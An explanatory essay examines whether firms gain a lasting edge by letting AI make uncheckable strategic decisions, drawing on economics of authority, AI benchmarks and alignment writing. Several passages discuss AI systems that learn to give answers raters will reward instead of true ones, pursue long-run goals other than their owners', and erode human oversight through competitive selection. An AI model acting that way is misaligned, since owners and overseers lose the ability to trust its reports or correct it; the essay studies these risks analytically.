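# Does handing uncheckable strategic decisions to AI early give a lasting competitive advantage?

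## What does the claim say, and which decisions does it cover?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already write analyses and recommendations for the people who run companies, governments and research laboratories. Those people still nearly always make the final decision on large strategic questions, such as which market to enter or which technology to fund. Some writers think that an organisation that lets AI make these decisions early, before anyone can show that it makes them well, will outcompete rivals that insist on checking first, and that its lead will last. If they are right, competition will push organisations to give AI systems this authority whether or not the evidence supports doing so.

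Two imaginary battery makers, Alder and Birch, illustrate the claim. Their situation comes from Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation that *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) used to test large language models. Each firm earns about 80% of its revenue from an established type of battery and about 20% from supercapacitors, a newer and unproven technology. Every year, each firm must divide a research budget of at most 3% of its forecast revenue between the two. Both firms have bought the same AI system. Alder spends the budget as the system decides, while Birch follows the system's recommendation only after the case for it has convinced an investment committee.

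The choice is hard because a firm's accounts in year two of the simulation don't show whether it is investing too little in supercapacitors or too much too soon. A single exploratory investment almost never pays off, because breakthroughs take several years of steady funding and sales can't grow quickly until then. Around the fourth year, foreign competitors push down prices for the core battery, and no manager can wholly avoid the damage. A firm that ignores supercapacitors can report strong profits over the simulation's eight years and still finish weaker than it began. A firm that moves too much money into them too soon deprives the core business of the cash that pays for the research, and can go bankrupt.

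Nobody can write a test for Alder's research split like the ones engineers use for computer code. An engineer who asks an AI system for a function that sorts invoices by date can run a set of tests and know within seconds whether it passes. Tests miss some faults, but a bad function usually causes problems soon, and the engineer can then restore the old one.

Allen and McDonald define strategic decisions as commitments of resources and courses of action that shape long-term performance, and they list five features that make these decisions unusually hard. The battery case has all five. It is complex, since the price of the core battery affects the revenue forecast, which limits the budget for everything else. The stakes are high. The commitments last several years and can only be partly undone. Feedback is late and noisy, since a good year may owe more to a competitor's troubles than to the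 research split. The uncertainty is also deep, because managers have no clear precedent or rule to follow. A strategic decision, then, is a commitment of resources that shapes long-term performance and is hard to reverse, which normally excludes a weekly price change.

### What "unverifiable" can mean

Sometimes the only difficulty is that nobody can check a choice before acting on it. Birch's committee can audit the system's figures and ask for another forecast, but it cannot observe the demand for supercapacitors in year six. Weather forecasts can't be checked in advance either, but people rely on them because each day's weather adds to the forecaster's record, and a good record can stand in for a check. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, cites algorithmic trading as a precedent. Once an accepted measure showed that machines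 performed better, competitive pressure soon led firms to hand them the decisions.

The results of other decisions are known only years later, so a track record builds too slowly to be much help. Suppose Alder makes one research split a year and each takes five years to assess. After a decade, Alder has about five results. The five-year periods overlap, so a single boom or slump affects all of them, and the vendor has probably replaced the systems that made the choices.

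The hardest cases are decisions that nobody can ever fully check, because nobody sees what the alternatives would have brought. Back Bay Battery is deterministic (the same choices always produce the same results), so Allen and McDonald could run it hundreds of times and compare, but a real firm gets only one run. If Alder thrives, it still does not know whether a different split would have done better, and if Birch's committee turns a proposal down, Birch never learns how the proposal would have turned out. Even with complete hindsight, two fair-minded directors could disagree about which strategy was better, because they might measure success differently. Among the 249 business-school students whose results Allen and McDonald collected, total profit and final-year revenue from the new technology had a correlation of −0.07, so a student's result on one measure barely predicted their result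 on the other.

An unverifiable decision is one whose quality nobody can reliably check before acting, and often not afterwards either. Alder, an early delegator, hands such decisions to AI before there is good evidence that the AI makes them well. Birch, a cautious rival, keeps human approval until that evidence exists. How much Birch loses by waiting depends heavily on whether and how soon the evidence becomes available. If a track record builds up within months, Birch loses little. If conclusive evidence will never arrive, waiting for it means never delegating, unless Birch accepts indirect evidence such as a record in simulations.

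*Can AI Do Strategy?* also gives four conditions that should determine how fast organisations delegate: whether people can score the decisions credibly and repeatedly, whether they can contain or reverse errors, whether they can state the objective, and whether someone is accountable for the outcome. It predicts that AI will enter strategy first where its performance is easiest to measure. The claim about early delegators is that organisations benefit from delegating the opposite kind of decision, where scoring is weakest and errors are hard to contain.

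### Advice, delegation and who really decides

Delegation means letting an AI system's choice take effect without a person having to judge its merits first. In advisory use, the system recommends and a person decides. *Can AI Do Strategy?* divides AI's role more finely into four tiers, which it compares to human jobs: an analyst who gathers information, an associate who proposes options, a unit manager who makes recurring decisions within fixed limits, and a chief executive who shapes the firm's direction. Alder has given its system the top-tier role for one decision, which few real organisations have done.

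These lines look clean on an organisation chart. In practice they blur, and economists had worked out why long before language models existed. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a principal (here, Birch's committee) and an agent (here, the AI system) look for a good project. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent learns it with probability e. The principal's favourite project earns her B. The agent's favourite earns her αB on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their aims agree. If the principal keeps the right to decide, she expects, before the cost of her own investigation:

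EB + (1 − E)eαB

When informed, she picks her favourite. Otherwise she approves whatever an informed agent proposes. If she gives the right to decide away, she expects:

eαB + (1 − e)EB

For given values of E and e, the difference is Ee(1 − α)B, which is the value to her of the right to decide. If, for illustration, B is 100, α is 0.6 and e is 0.8, a committee that fully understands half the proposals it sees (E = 0.5) gains 16 by keeping the decision, while one that fully understands one in twenty (E = 0.05) gains 1.6.

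In this model, formal approval adds almost nothing when a decision is truly unverifiable, because the committee has no basis for its vote. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal approves whatever is recommended for fear of picking something worse, and overload and urgency make this more likely because they leave her less time to learn. If Birch's committee signs every recommendation unexamined, Birch has delegated the decisions, even if the minutes record them as the committee's. Alder then has no edge from skipping approval, because a firm that approves everything unexamined ends up with the same research split as a firm with no approval at all.

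The model depends on assumptions that an early delegator cannot take for granted. In the model, an agent who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, whereas a language model may give a fluent answer anyway. The principal is also willing to approve proposals unchecked only because, in the basic version, the agent's favourite project does her no harm. Aghion and Tirole also consider a case in which one of the possible projects would lose money. The principal can then refuse to approve a proposal until the agent has shown her that it is not the losing project. This works with hard information, which she can verify at once, such as a passed software test. It fails with soft information, which she can only treat as a suggestion, such as the system's opinion about supercapacitor demand in year six. A calculation that Birch would stay solvent through a specified slump might be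 hard enough, though, and the committee could insist on seeing it even if it could not judge the rest of the proposal.

One of Aghion and Tirole's reasons for delegating applies poorly to AI. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so giving him the decision raises his effort. Rejecting software's recommendations doesn't make it search less thoroughly, although the people who supply its data might put in less effort.

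A better argument for Alder comes from *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002), which compares delegating with asking for advice. When adviser and principal want different things, the adviser has reason to slant his report and the principal has reason to discount it, so information gets lost. Dessein shows that a principal prefers to delegate to a better-informed agent as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to her uncertainty about the environment. Keeping a veto typically lowers her expected payoff unless the conflict is extreme. Birch's uncertainty is very large, so keeping a veto could lower its expected payoff considerably. The form of authority does not matter in every model, however. Deimen and Szalay describe one in which the adviser reports honestly, the principal takes the advice at face value, and the outcome is the same as under delegation.

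Dessein assumes that the agent is better informed, but Alder has not yet established this about its system, and it does not know how far the system's aims differ from its own. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies this literature to commercial AI and points out that the vendor's training builds in value judgments that customers can neither see nor renegotiate. In what Park calls "stacked delegation", the firm hands its judgment to a system whose limits an outside company has set. A system that lists the options and frames the trade-offs can also gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. If Birch's committee sees only three splits that the system has selected, the system has made much of the decision before the committee meets.

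### Four conditions

A durable edge is a lead that persists after rivals have had time to adopt the same systems and practices. For Alder to get one by delegating early, four things must all be true:

1. The AI judges better than the people who would otherwise decide.
2. The firm must hand over authority to get the benefit, because advice alone would not deliver it.
3. The firm survives the AI's errors.
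4. The lead outlasts imitation.

If the AI does not judge better, Alder reaches an equally good or worse research split a few months sooner than Birch. Speed has some value, but firms in the simulation run out of cash by committing quickly to the wrong technology. The evidence on whether AI judges better is mixed even within Allen and McDonald's own test, where some models beat the average student and several newer ones did worse.

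If the AI has better judgement than Birch's committee, but its recommendation persuades the committee to approve it the same week, both firms fund the same research and Alder gains nothing by handing over the decision. The claim therefore needs a reason why requiring approval destroys value, and the battery case suggests a few. A committee that takes two years to convince starts a long research programme two years late. A divided committee may compromise by giving every project a little, and spreading money too thinly is a common way to fail in Back Bay Battery. Or the committee may approve only what it would have chosen anyway, and so reject the AI's best ideas along with its worst.

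Making better decisions on average doesn't guarantee survival. Alder's system could choose better than Birch's committee in most years but once move so much money into supercapacitors that the core business collapses. The simulation dismisses a manager after three consecutive years of losses, or after a single year in which unit sales fall 50% short of forecast, so a dismissed manager gets no credit for good decisions they would have made later. Ruin is a loss that removes an actor from the competition, such as bankruptcy for a firm or defeat for a state. The ruin rate is the probability of ruin in a given period, usually a year.

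Even a delegator that judges well and survives may not keep its lead. Say Alder dominates the supercapacitor market by year six. Birch sees that delegation has worked and dissolves its committee in year seven. That makes Birch a fast follower, a cautious rival that copies a practice soon after others have shown that it works. Birch already owns the same AI system, so Alder stays ahead only if it has built up something else that Birch cannot buy or copy quickly, perhaps years of cumulative research.

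The claim is true only if all four conditions hold, so it is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives each condition a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about a 24% chance.

### "Some early delegator will win" and "I should delegate early"

People who defend early delegation often switch between two statements that need different evidence. One is a prediction that at least one of the firms that delegate early will end up in the lead. The other is advice to a particular firm to delegate early.

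If a hundred firms like Alder each had an independent 5% chance of a spectacular success and a 60% chance of bankruptcy, the probability that at least one would succeed is above 99%. Business magazines would profile the winner, and it would be true that an early delegator beat the cautious firms. But each firm had a 95% chance of missing that success, and about sixty would have gone bankrupt. Whether the bet was wise for any one firm depends on how large the prize was, how bad the other outcomes were, and what the firm would have earned by waiting, and the winner's story would include almost none of that information.

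The prediction about the crowd can still matter a great deal to Birch. If one of the hundred firms is likely to take over the market and hold it, Birch has a problem, even though delegating early was a poor bet for each firm.

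## Why might the first to delegate pull ahead?

The argument for going first starts with proposals that nobody at Birch can understand. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want), gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2018), an organisation that gives career advice. In his example, an AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with an argument from physics that no human can make sense of. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they refuse every time, they permanently give up many things the system could have done for them.

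Suppose Alder and Birch both own the same system, which can produce forty possible research splits, and Birch's committee can follow the reasoning behind twenty-five of them. Alder can pick from all forty and Birch only from those twenty-five, so Alder's best option is at least as good as Birch's. For a lasting lead, one of the fifteen splits that Birch can't follow must also be better than every split it can, and the system must be able to tell that one from the other fourteen. The lead must then last even if Birch imitates Alder.

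Christiano has given reasons to believe several of these premises. He was worried that people might lose influence to AI systems with their own goals, and he wasn't advising firms to delegate early, so his arguments need some adapting to apply here.

### Facts that nobody can check

Christiano argued in 2020 that the best plan may be one people can't follow, because success often depends on what he calls inaccessible information. He counts a fact as accessible if people can check it themselves, or if a model they trained on checkable facts also reports it correctly. All other facts are inaccessible. For example, people can check what Alice says next but not what she is thinking, and they can read a bank statement without knowing how much money they could really spend. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics.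 Researchers there train a model on a few hundred days of observations, and it accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead. They can check every forecast against the sky, but the forecasts don't explain why the planets move as they do.

Christiano thinks ignoring inaccessible facts would be a serious handicap. He imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B tests, which compare two versions on an easily measured result. The company would deplete whatever it couldn't measure, so its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience, its research would stall and regulators would turn against it. He fears that people who insist on checkable measures will lose to advanced AI systems in much the same way. Birch's committee could make this mistake by favouring the core battery every year, because battery revenue appears in the accounts and growing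 expertise in supercapacitors doesn't.

Real committees are less limited than the A/B company, though. An experienced manager who senses that a supplier is about to fail also relies on knowledge she can't fully explain, and firms often act on such hunches. Birch is therefore choosing between its own people's unexplained judgment and the system's. The A/B company example shows that a firm needs some unexplained judgment, but not whose is better.

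Christiano's argument also poses a problem for Alder, because developers can only reward answers that look right to them. A system might learn to report what it has worked out, or to give whatever answer its trainers will rate most highly. Both habits produce true answers to questions the trainers can check. On other questions the answers can differ, and the training score can't show which habit the system has learned. Christiano thinks the second habit could be easier to learn, because a system that already predicts its trainers' ratings needs little extra machinery to satisfy them, while honest reporting requires translating its internal workings into words people understand. So if Alder's managers ask whether a research split will leave the firm in a strong position in year six, they could get the most convincing answer instead of the true one.

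Christiano also notes that a system can serve its owner well only if it aims at the particular thing the owner wants, which may be impossible to check, but it can be dangerous if it aims effectively at some long-run goal, even one the owner doesn't want. For example, a system trained to maximise a reward over the next fifty minutes might keep maximising something similar over fifty years. Unchecked planning could then outperform checked planning and Alder could still lose, because the gains would go to the system's target and not to the firm.

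### Can a cautious rival use the same strategy?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano said that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, careful people could keep what they had and take their time. In practice, those who develop technology faster tend to get a larger share of resources, many of them still unclaimed, so people who want to go slowly can't. He guessed the problem might be about a third as large without this pressure. But he doubted that the earliest developers of advanced AI would get a huge advantage. He thought it much more likely that they would be working in a world already full of AI almost as good as theirs, with little breathing room. That is a reason to expect Alder's lead to be short.

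Another argument for the same conclusion is named after strategy stealing in game theory. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) applies the idea loosely to competition between people and AI systems. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later.

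If the assumption holds, shares of influence should stay roughly constant. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. Christiano borrows an argument from Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, that the people could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each gaining influence as effectively. By symmetry, people should then end up with 99% of the total.

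In the comments under his post, Christiano explains that the aligned AI "steals" a strategy by using whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find it. Birch therefore doesn't need to see or understand Alder's plan, because it can run the same search on its own copy of the system. It must then be willing to act on the result, which a committee that insists on following the reasoning won't do. Under this assumption, a firm that delegates late to trustworthy AI is protected, but one that never delegates gets little protection. Alder's early start is worth only what Alder gained before Birch began delegating.

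Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, several of which concern decisions that nobody can check. He considers alignment the most important. If developers could build powerful AI only with certain goals, only people who shared those goals could use it. For example, if AI systems reliably pursued only market share, a firm that wanted market share could delegate safely, but a firm that cared more about battery safety could not. A related worry is that large groups may work better when they pursue measurable goals, which could lead society to pursue long-term versions of today's short-term metrics.

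Human approval can also become a weak point. If an AI system defines its aims as whatever a certain person wants, a competitor can redirect the system by persuading that person. Birch's committee is vulnerable to this, unlike a system with a fixed target, although an opponent might be able to mislead that system too. Actors who care less about disaster can also use productive but risky strategies that careful actors can't copy. Christiano didn't think recklessness mattered much overall, because causing human extinction deliberately seemed much easier to him than causing it by accident. His reason doesn't apply to firms, which often go bankrupt without anyone intending it.

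Lukas Finnveden points out in a comment under Christiano's post that Taylor's argument requires a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always another's loss. Real competitors can also destroy value or threaten to. If Alder's system started a price war that ruined the market for both firms, Birch could hardly protect itself by starting another.

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to reason with. He adds that a large majority could stop a minority from doing something harmful without copying the minority. Regulators or major customers could stop Alder this way by requiring human approval of every firm's largest commitments. Birch's caution would then not put it at a disadvantage to its rivals.

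### Wei Dai's objection

Birch might try to keep its system answerable to the committee's wishes while letting it plan as well as Alder's. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, argued in a comment on Christiano's post that these aims conflict, because users make mistakes that an ideal strategist pursuing their true goals would not. For example, they may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to use it. An AI system that respects such mistakes will do worse than one that overrides them, especially when rivals are ready to exploit human error.

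Christiano replied that Wei Dai was reading "short-term preferences" too narrowly. He meant something more like "make me money, and make sure that I stay in control of it" than "start a car company", which leaves the AI free to choose the means. He also meant what the user would want after careful reflection, which may differ from what the user says today.

Wei Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that the term was being used narrowly in discussions of safety and broadly in discussions of competitiveness. He also asked what would happen if the user didn't notice that a resource was valuable. Christiano replied that a user who expects rivals' resources to prove more useful would want the AI to gather the same ones, so the AI would do it.

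Wei Dai's counterexample was a game of chess against a superhuman program. The human player can see that the program is taking better positions, but this doesn't help her take better positions herself. She can only hand all her moves to her own program and let it play to win. The exchange ended without agreement after Christiano wrote that he wouldn't have much time to continue. In 2020, though, he accepted that what a user would want on reflection may be inaccessible, because it depends on how good the user's situation actually is.

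Wei Dai's chess example is a strong argument against letting a committee veto whatever it can't follow. It is weaker support for Alder's decision than it seems, because a chess program soon builds up a record that people can rely on. The player hands over her moves knowing that programs play better than she does, whereas Alder hands over its research budget without knowing that the AI will manage it better.

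Birch could also accept plans that its committee can evaluate but not understand, an option that Wei Dai and another commenter, Issa Rice, helped to spell out. A plan is understandable if a person can grasp the reasons for it, and evaluable if the person can run some procedure, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, that scores it reliably. Christiano's research aimed at evaluation. He proposed that a person oversee an AI system with the help of several copies of its current version, so that the overseer's abilities grow along with the system's. Birch could use such assistants to score plans and reject those that scored badly. Christiano says the person's part would by then be small, and he expects the method eventually to fail to bring out some facts. But requiring a good score would still exclude far fewer good plans than requiring understanding.

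### Selection without persuasion

Delegation could spread even if no manager found any of these arguments convincing. If firms that delegate grow faster for any reason, they will make up more of the economy over time. Dan Hendrycks made a well-known version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that competition among companies and armed forces favours AI systems that act with less human oversight. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work and judgment in many small steps, even if no AI system seizes power.

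Bohnsack and de Wet (2025), in *AI is the Strategy*, expect firms to hand over more and more decisions until AI runs much of the business. They call rivalry between such firms at machine speed "synthetic competition". A committee that meets once a month couldn't keep up with a rival that changes its prices every few seconds. Bohnsack and de Wet's two cases are getswan.ai, an Israeli startup that aims to run autonomously by design, and an imagined version of the airline Ryanair reorganised around AI. These cases show how such a firm might work, but not that it would earn more than its rivals. Speed also matters much less for a six-year research programme than for pricing seats on tomorrow's flight.

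Selection can be slow, too. Suppose that delegating firms start with 1% of a market and grow by 10% a year, while cautious firms grow by 7%. If nobody changes policy, the delegators need about 166 years to reach half the market. If the delegators grow by 50% a year instead, they need about 14 years. So selection alone can reshape an industry within a normal planning horizon only if the advantage is very large. With a smaller advantage, cautious managers have plenty of time to notice and copy the early delegators, which ends the delegators' lead.

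The bigger weakness is that selection arguments assume that delegating uncheckable decisions is more successful. They explain only how a more successful practice spreads without anyone understanding why it works. People also do much of the selecting. Customers, lenders and insurers choose which firms to deal with, and they may prefer firms whose decisions somebody can explain. This objection is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, since lenders and insurers may also hand their own decisions to AI. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns humanity's influence as a whole, and it could be right even if every firm delegated within the same few years and none gained a lead.

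### Good plans among the rejected ones

Christiano's point about the particle accelerator shows that refusing whatever one can't understand has a drawback, but not that dropping this rule leaves a company better off. Alder benefits only if the plans its system actually picks from those the rule excludes do better, on average, than the plans Birch would have approved.

Suppose that a pick from the excluded group turns out well with probability q. A good pick earns G more than the best plan that Birch can follow, and a bad pick earns L less. Delegating pays on average if

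qG > (1 − q)L

which is the same as q > L/(G + L). Say two of the fifteen excluded plans are good, each worth an extra $50 million, and the other thirteen are bad. A random pick is good about 13% of the time. If a bad pick costs $8 million, Alder's system must be right at least 14% of the time, so it only has to do slightly better than chance. If a bad pick costs $50 million, the system must be right half the time, which is almost four times as often as chance. Both versions contain the same two excellent plans that Birch's committee would reject.

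The excluded plans may disappoint, because a system that ranks forty plans by its own profit estimates will put some good plans at the top along with some whose profits it has overestimated. Birch's committee can catch some of the overestimates among the twenty-five plans it can follow, but none among the other fifteen. The more plans the system searches, the more chances it has to find one that looks better than it is. But committees also mistakenly reject good plans, and a committee that throws out anything unfamiliar may lose more than it saves.

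Birch could try to find out by giving a small part of its budget to a plan whose reasoning it can't follow. This works when a small trial resembles the full commitment, as it often does with a new price or an advertisement. It works poorly in Back Bay Battery, where breakthroughs take years of steady funding, so small trials of a sound plan and a foolish one would probably both return nothing. Alder's case is therefore strongest for decisions that a firm can't test in pieces, but evidence about q is also hardest to get for those decisions.

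### What authority adds to analysis

In his working paper *AI as Strategist* (2025), the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans models what a firm might gain by giving AI authority over its strategy. He builds on a theory by Eric Van den Steen, which defines a strategy as the smallest set of choices that can guide all the others. In the model, a human or AI strategist pays to investigate one decision and announces a choice. Revenue depends on how well each choice suits the market and how well the choices fit together.

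Gans wrote a shorter account for managers, *AI as strategist*, in the winter 2026 issue of *Rotman Management*. It compares human and AI strategists on four dimensions: the cost of investigating, the accuracy of their beliefs, how well they win agreement from the managers who carry out the strategy, and how effectively they control decisions. Gans expects AI to investigate more cheaply and to be more accurate in stable, well-documented settings. He expects people to be better at winning agreement where success depends on tacit knowledge and relationships. People can also use AI's cheap analysis without giving up all strategic authority. He would leave people in charge where uncertainty is high and judgment matters most. He counts research investments among the ambiguous decisions where people have the advantage, so his advice favours Birch.

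The model also shows what control adds to advice. Let s be the probability that the AI's choice is right, m the probability that the manager's own choice is right, and a the probability that the manager follows the AI's advice. If the AI controls the decision, the choice is right with probability s. If it only advises, the probability is sa + (1 − a)m, so control adds (1 − a)(s − m). With figures from one of Gans's examples (s = 0.9, m = 0.7 and a = 0.6), control raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.90. If s is really 0.6, control lowers it from 0.64 to 0.60. Handing over authority therefore helps most when the AI is accurate and managers won't follow its advice. In another version of the paper, Gans concludes that an opaque AI needs formal control for its expertise to be useful, whereas a transparent one can guide people through influence. This is good support for Alder's view that advice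 isn't enough, but only if s is larger than m. Gans assumes that AI has the advantage in data-rich settings and people in ambiguous ones, and he admits that this split extrapolates from stereotypes about people and machines.

Some of the gains in the model don't require better judgment. A strategist with control can create value by making a firm's choices fit together, even if its individual choices are no more accurate than the managers'. Alder's factories and sales teams could plan around a research split as soon as the system set it, while Birch's might wait months for the committee. Gans also suggests that an AI strategist can commit to building capacity more credibly than a person can, because rivals think a program is less likely to reverse a decision. If Birch believed that Alder's system would build a supercapacitor plant whatever happened, it might not build one itself. But Birch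 could get much of the benefit of coordination by deciding faster and keeping to its decisions, and Alder's commitment depends on its managers' willingness to leave the system running. Gans adds that when AI-led firms expand capacity and human-led rivals respond with new products, the whole industry may invest more and earn less.

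## Does AI make better strategic decisions than people?

Gans's case for giving an AI system control depends on the system being right more often than the managers it overrules, and he assumes figures for both. Measuring those figures is difficult because a strategic decision that people can score reliably is no longer unverifiable. A researcher who wants to know whether AI would split a research budget well therefore has to test it on a substitute that can be scored. She can ask experts to rate the AI's reasoning, build an artificial market in which every choice has a known result, or use real events that will be settled within weeks. Expert ratings can cover almost any decision but are the furthest of the three from real results. Real outcomes are the best measure, but only a few kinds of decision produce them soon enough.

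### Expert ratings

*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, 2025) compared six boards of human executives with one board of AI chatbots. According to *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026), every board had the same agenda and a two-hour meeting. Independent experts and AI assessors scored the boards on eight criteria, and the AI board scored higher on almost all of them. The assessors complained that the human directors went in circles over their options, made little use of the reading and rarely turned a strategy into targets. The AI directors quoted figures from the documents and finished with clear next steps, but they did worse on the informal and personal side of governance.

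The boards discussed a business case, so nobody found out whose strategy would have worked. Six of the eight criteria assess the meeting rather than the decision: collective learning, participation, use of facts, fairness, depth of exploration and the performance of the chair. A board could do well on all six and still choose the wrong market. There was also only one AI board, so we can't tell how much the result would change if the researchers built another.

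Human boards can also fix some of their faults easily by using AI as an adviser. Directors who haven't read their papers can ask an AI system for a summary. Shekshnia suggested this to Stern, along with using AI to work out scenarios that management has left out. INSEAD's summary of *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* likewise presents AI boards as planning tools, not as replacements for directors.

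Older studies of business plans also relied on ratings. For *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) randomly picked five successful and five rejected applications to a European start-up accelerator and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each plan. Evaluators preferred the AI versions by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a plan from the 50th percentile to the 56th. In a second study, the model's ratings of start-up plans had a correlation of 0.52 with those of experienced investors. Doshi and colleagues (2025) had groups of language models compare pairs of business models, first 60 written by AI and then 60 real plans from an American university competition. The individual models were often inconsistent and biased, but their combined rankings resembled those of human experts. Neither paper tested whether the experts were right, so agreement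 with them doesn't establish that the AI judged the plans well.

An expert who rates a strategy can't see its results, so she judges whether the plan is clear, cites figures and deals with obvious objections. Bad strategies can have these qualities too. In an experiment summarised by Allen and McDonald, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On a range of tasks, consultants with access to GPT-4 produced work that scored more than 40% higher for quality. But one business case had a correct answer, which consultants could find only by making sense of noisy data about a particular firm. Those who used GPT-4 on that case were 19 percentage points less likely to recommend the right course, yet their write-ups got higher marks than those written without it. If the researchers had collected only ratings, they would have concluded that AI helped with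 this case too.

Language models may be especially prone to this problem if, as Christiano feared, training teaches them to give whatever answer people will rate most highly. Experts may then rate a model's answer highly only because the model has learned to win high ratings.

### A simulated market

Allen and McDonald used the Back Bay Battery simulation, rather than raters, to produce the results. They tested 21 proprietary and 13 open-source models. In each simulated year, a program gave the model the information a human player would see. The model returned 14 numbers, covering sales forecasts, prices and research spending for both technologies, with a written explanation of its strategy. The program then entered the numbers and collected the results. Each run lasted up to eight simulated years.

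Many business schools use this simulation, so the models' training data could have included advice on how to win it. Allen and McDonald therefore rewrote the briefing and renamed everything that could identify the case. The firm became "EnergyCo" and supercapacitors became "Quantum Storage Cells". To check whether this worked, they asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, and four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials. When they asked about the EnergyCo simulation, none gave useful advice. Four made up a simulation and two replied that they didn't know it. This is reassuring, but a model could still recognise the case from its combination of an ageing product, a promising new one and a research budget too small for both.

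The score combines three results: total profit (P), total revenue (R) and final-year revenue from the new technology (T). Allen and McDonald rescaled each one so that the worst run in the data got 0 and the best got 1, and then took the average:

score = (P + R + T) / 3

OpenAI's o3-mini, a light reasoning model released in early 2025, had the highest average score, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the average of the 249 MBA students. The open-source models generally did much worse than the proprietary ones. Surprisingly, the most advanced models from later in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below the students. Up to o4-mini, models that did better on PhD-level science questions also ran the battery firm better, but this relationship reversed among the later models.

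The later models put too much into the core business. GPT-5 explained one decision as "Pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times" (QSC is the disguised name for supercapacitors). Models like it earned high profits but sold very little of the new technology. The simulation also dismissed them earlier, but the pattern was similar when Allen and McDonald switched to an easier mode without dismissals.

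However, how bad the later models look depends on how the score weights each measure. Suppose one run scores 0.9 for profit, 0.4 for revenue and 0.1 for the new technology, while another scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. With equal weights, the second run wins 0.63 to 0.47. If the owners care mostly about profit and weight it at 80%, with 10% for each of the others, the first wins 0.77 to 0.61. The standard instructions asked the models only to make the year's strategic decisions and didn't say what the owners wanted, so GPT-5 may have been pursuing a different goal from the one the score measures.

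Allen and McDonald tested this explanation by adding instructions that emphasised the emerging technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still did worse than the lighter models with the original instructions. But o3-mini, the best performer, got much worse. It spent so much on the new technology that the core business suffered, and it was dismissed before the simulation ended. Alder would also have to write instructions for its system, without knowing which emphasis would help and which would ruin the firm.

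The comparison with people is rougher than the comparison between models. The students spent one to two hours on the exercise at home, during a course that covered disruptive technologies, so they probably expected the old product to decline. Allen and McDonald treat the students' scores as context, not as a fair comparison. Birch's committee would also know its own customers and factories far better than a student knows a fictional company.

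Back Bay Battery is also designed to teach that firms should invest in a new technology before the old one fades, so its designers decided in advance that well-timed spending on supercapacitors could pay off. Real firms come across many promising technologies that never work, and a manager who turns most of them down may be right. The later models' caution was a mistake in this simulation but might be less of one in an industry where most new technologies fail.

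Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports another mixed result from a simulated car industry, where AI beat people on profit and market share but coped badly with unpredictable events. The newest models in Allen and McDonald's test date from December 2025. The project's public site, *BBB Benchmark*, describes the same improvement followed by a "recent regression". Later models may have lost their bias towards the core business or become more biased towards it.

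### Ventures with unknown results

A simulation can only reward strategies that its designers thought of. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, used real events instead. They asked people and language models which of 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. Each project had a goal of at least $10,000, was still raising money, and had launched after the models' training data ended. The forecasters made their predictions over three days in the autumn of 2025, and the researchers published them before the results came in, so nobody could have looked up the answers.

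The models and the people all worked from anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out the project's name and the money it had raised. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, with the order reversed the second time to cancel out any preference for whichever came first, making 870 comparisons in total. A project's rank depended on how many comparisons it won. The same 870 comparisons were split among 346 people with management experience. Three investors with MBA training were filmed ranking all 30 projects on paper, without any technology.

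In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order matched the real one, and 0 means it was no better than a random order. The last column shows how much money a forecaster's top five projects raised, as a share of what the true top five raised.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
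| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Guessing at random | 0 | 50% | 19% |

Most of the GPT-5 models also did well, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.71. Gemini's lead over the combined managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain, because with only 30 projects it just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, and broadly the same models did well, though with lower correlations. No people were tested on these, so the comparison with people is based on the original 30 projects and three investors.

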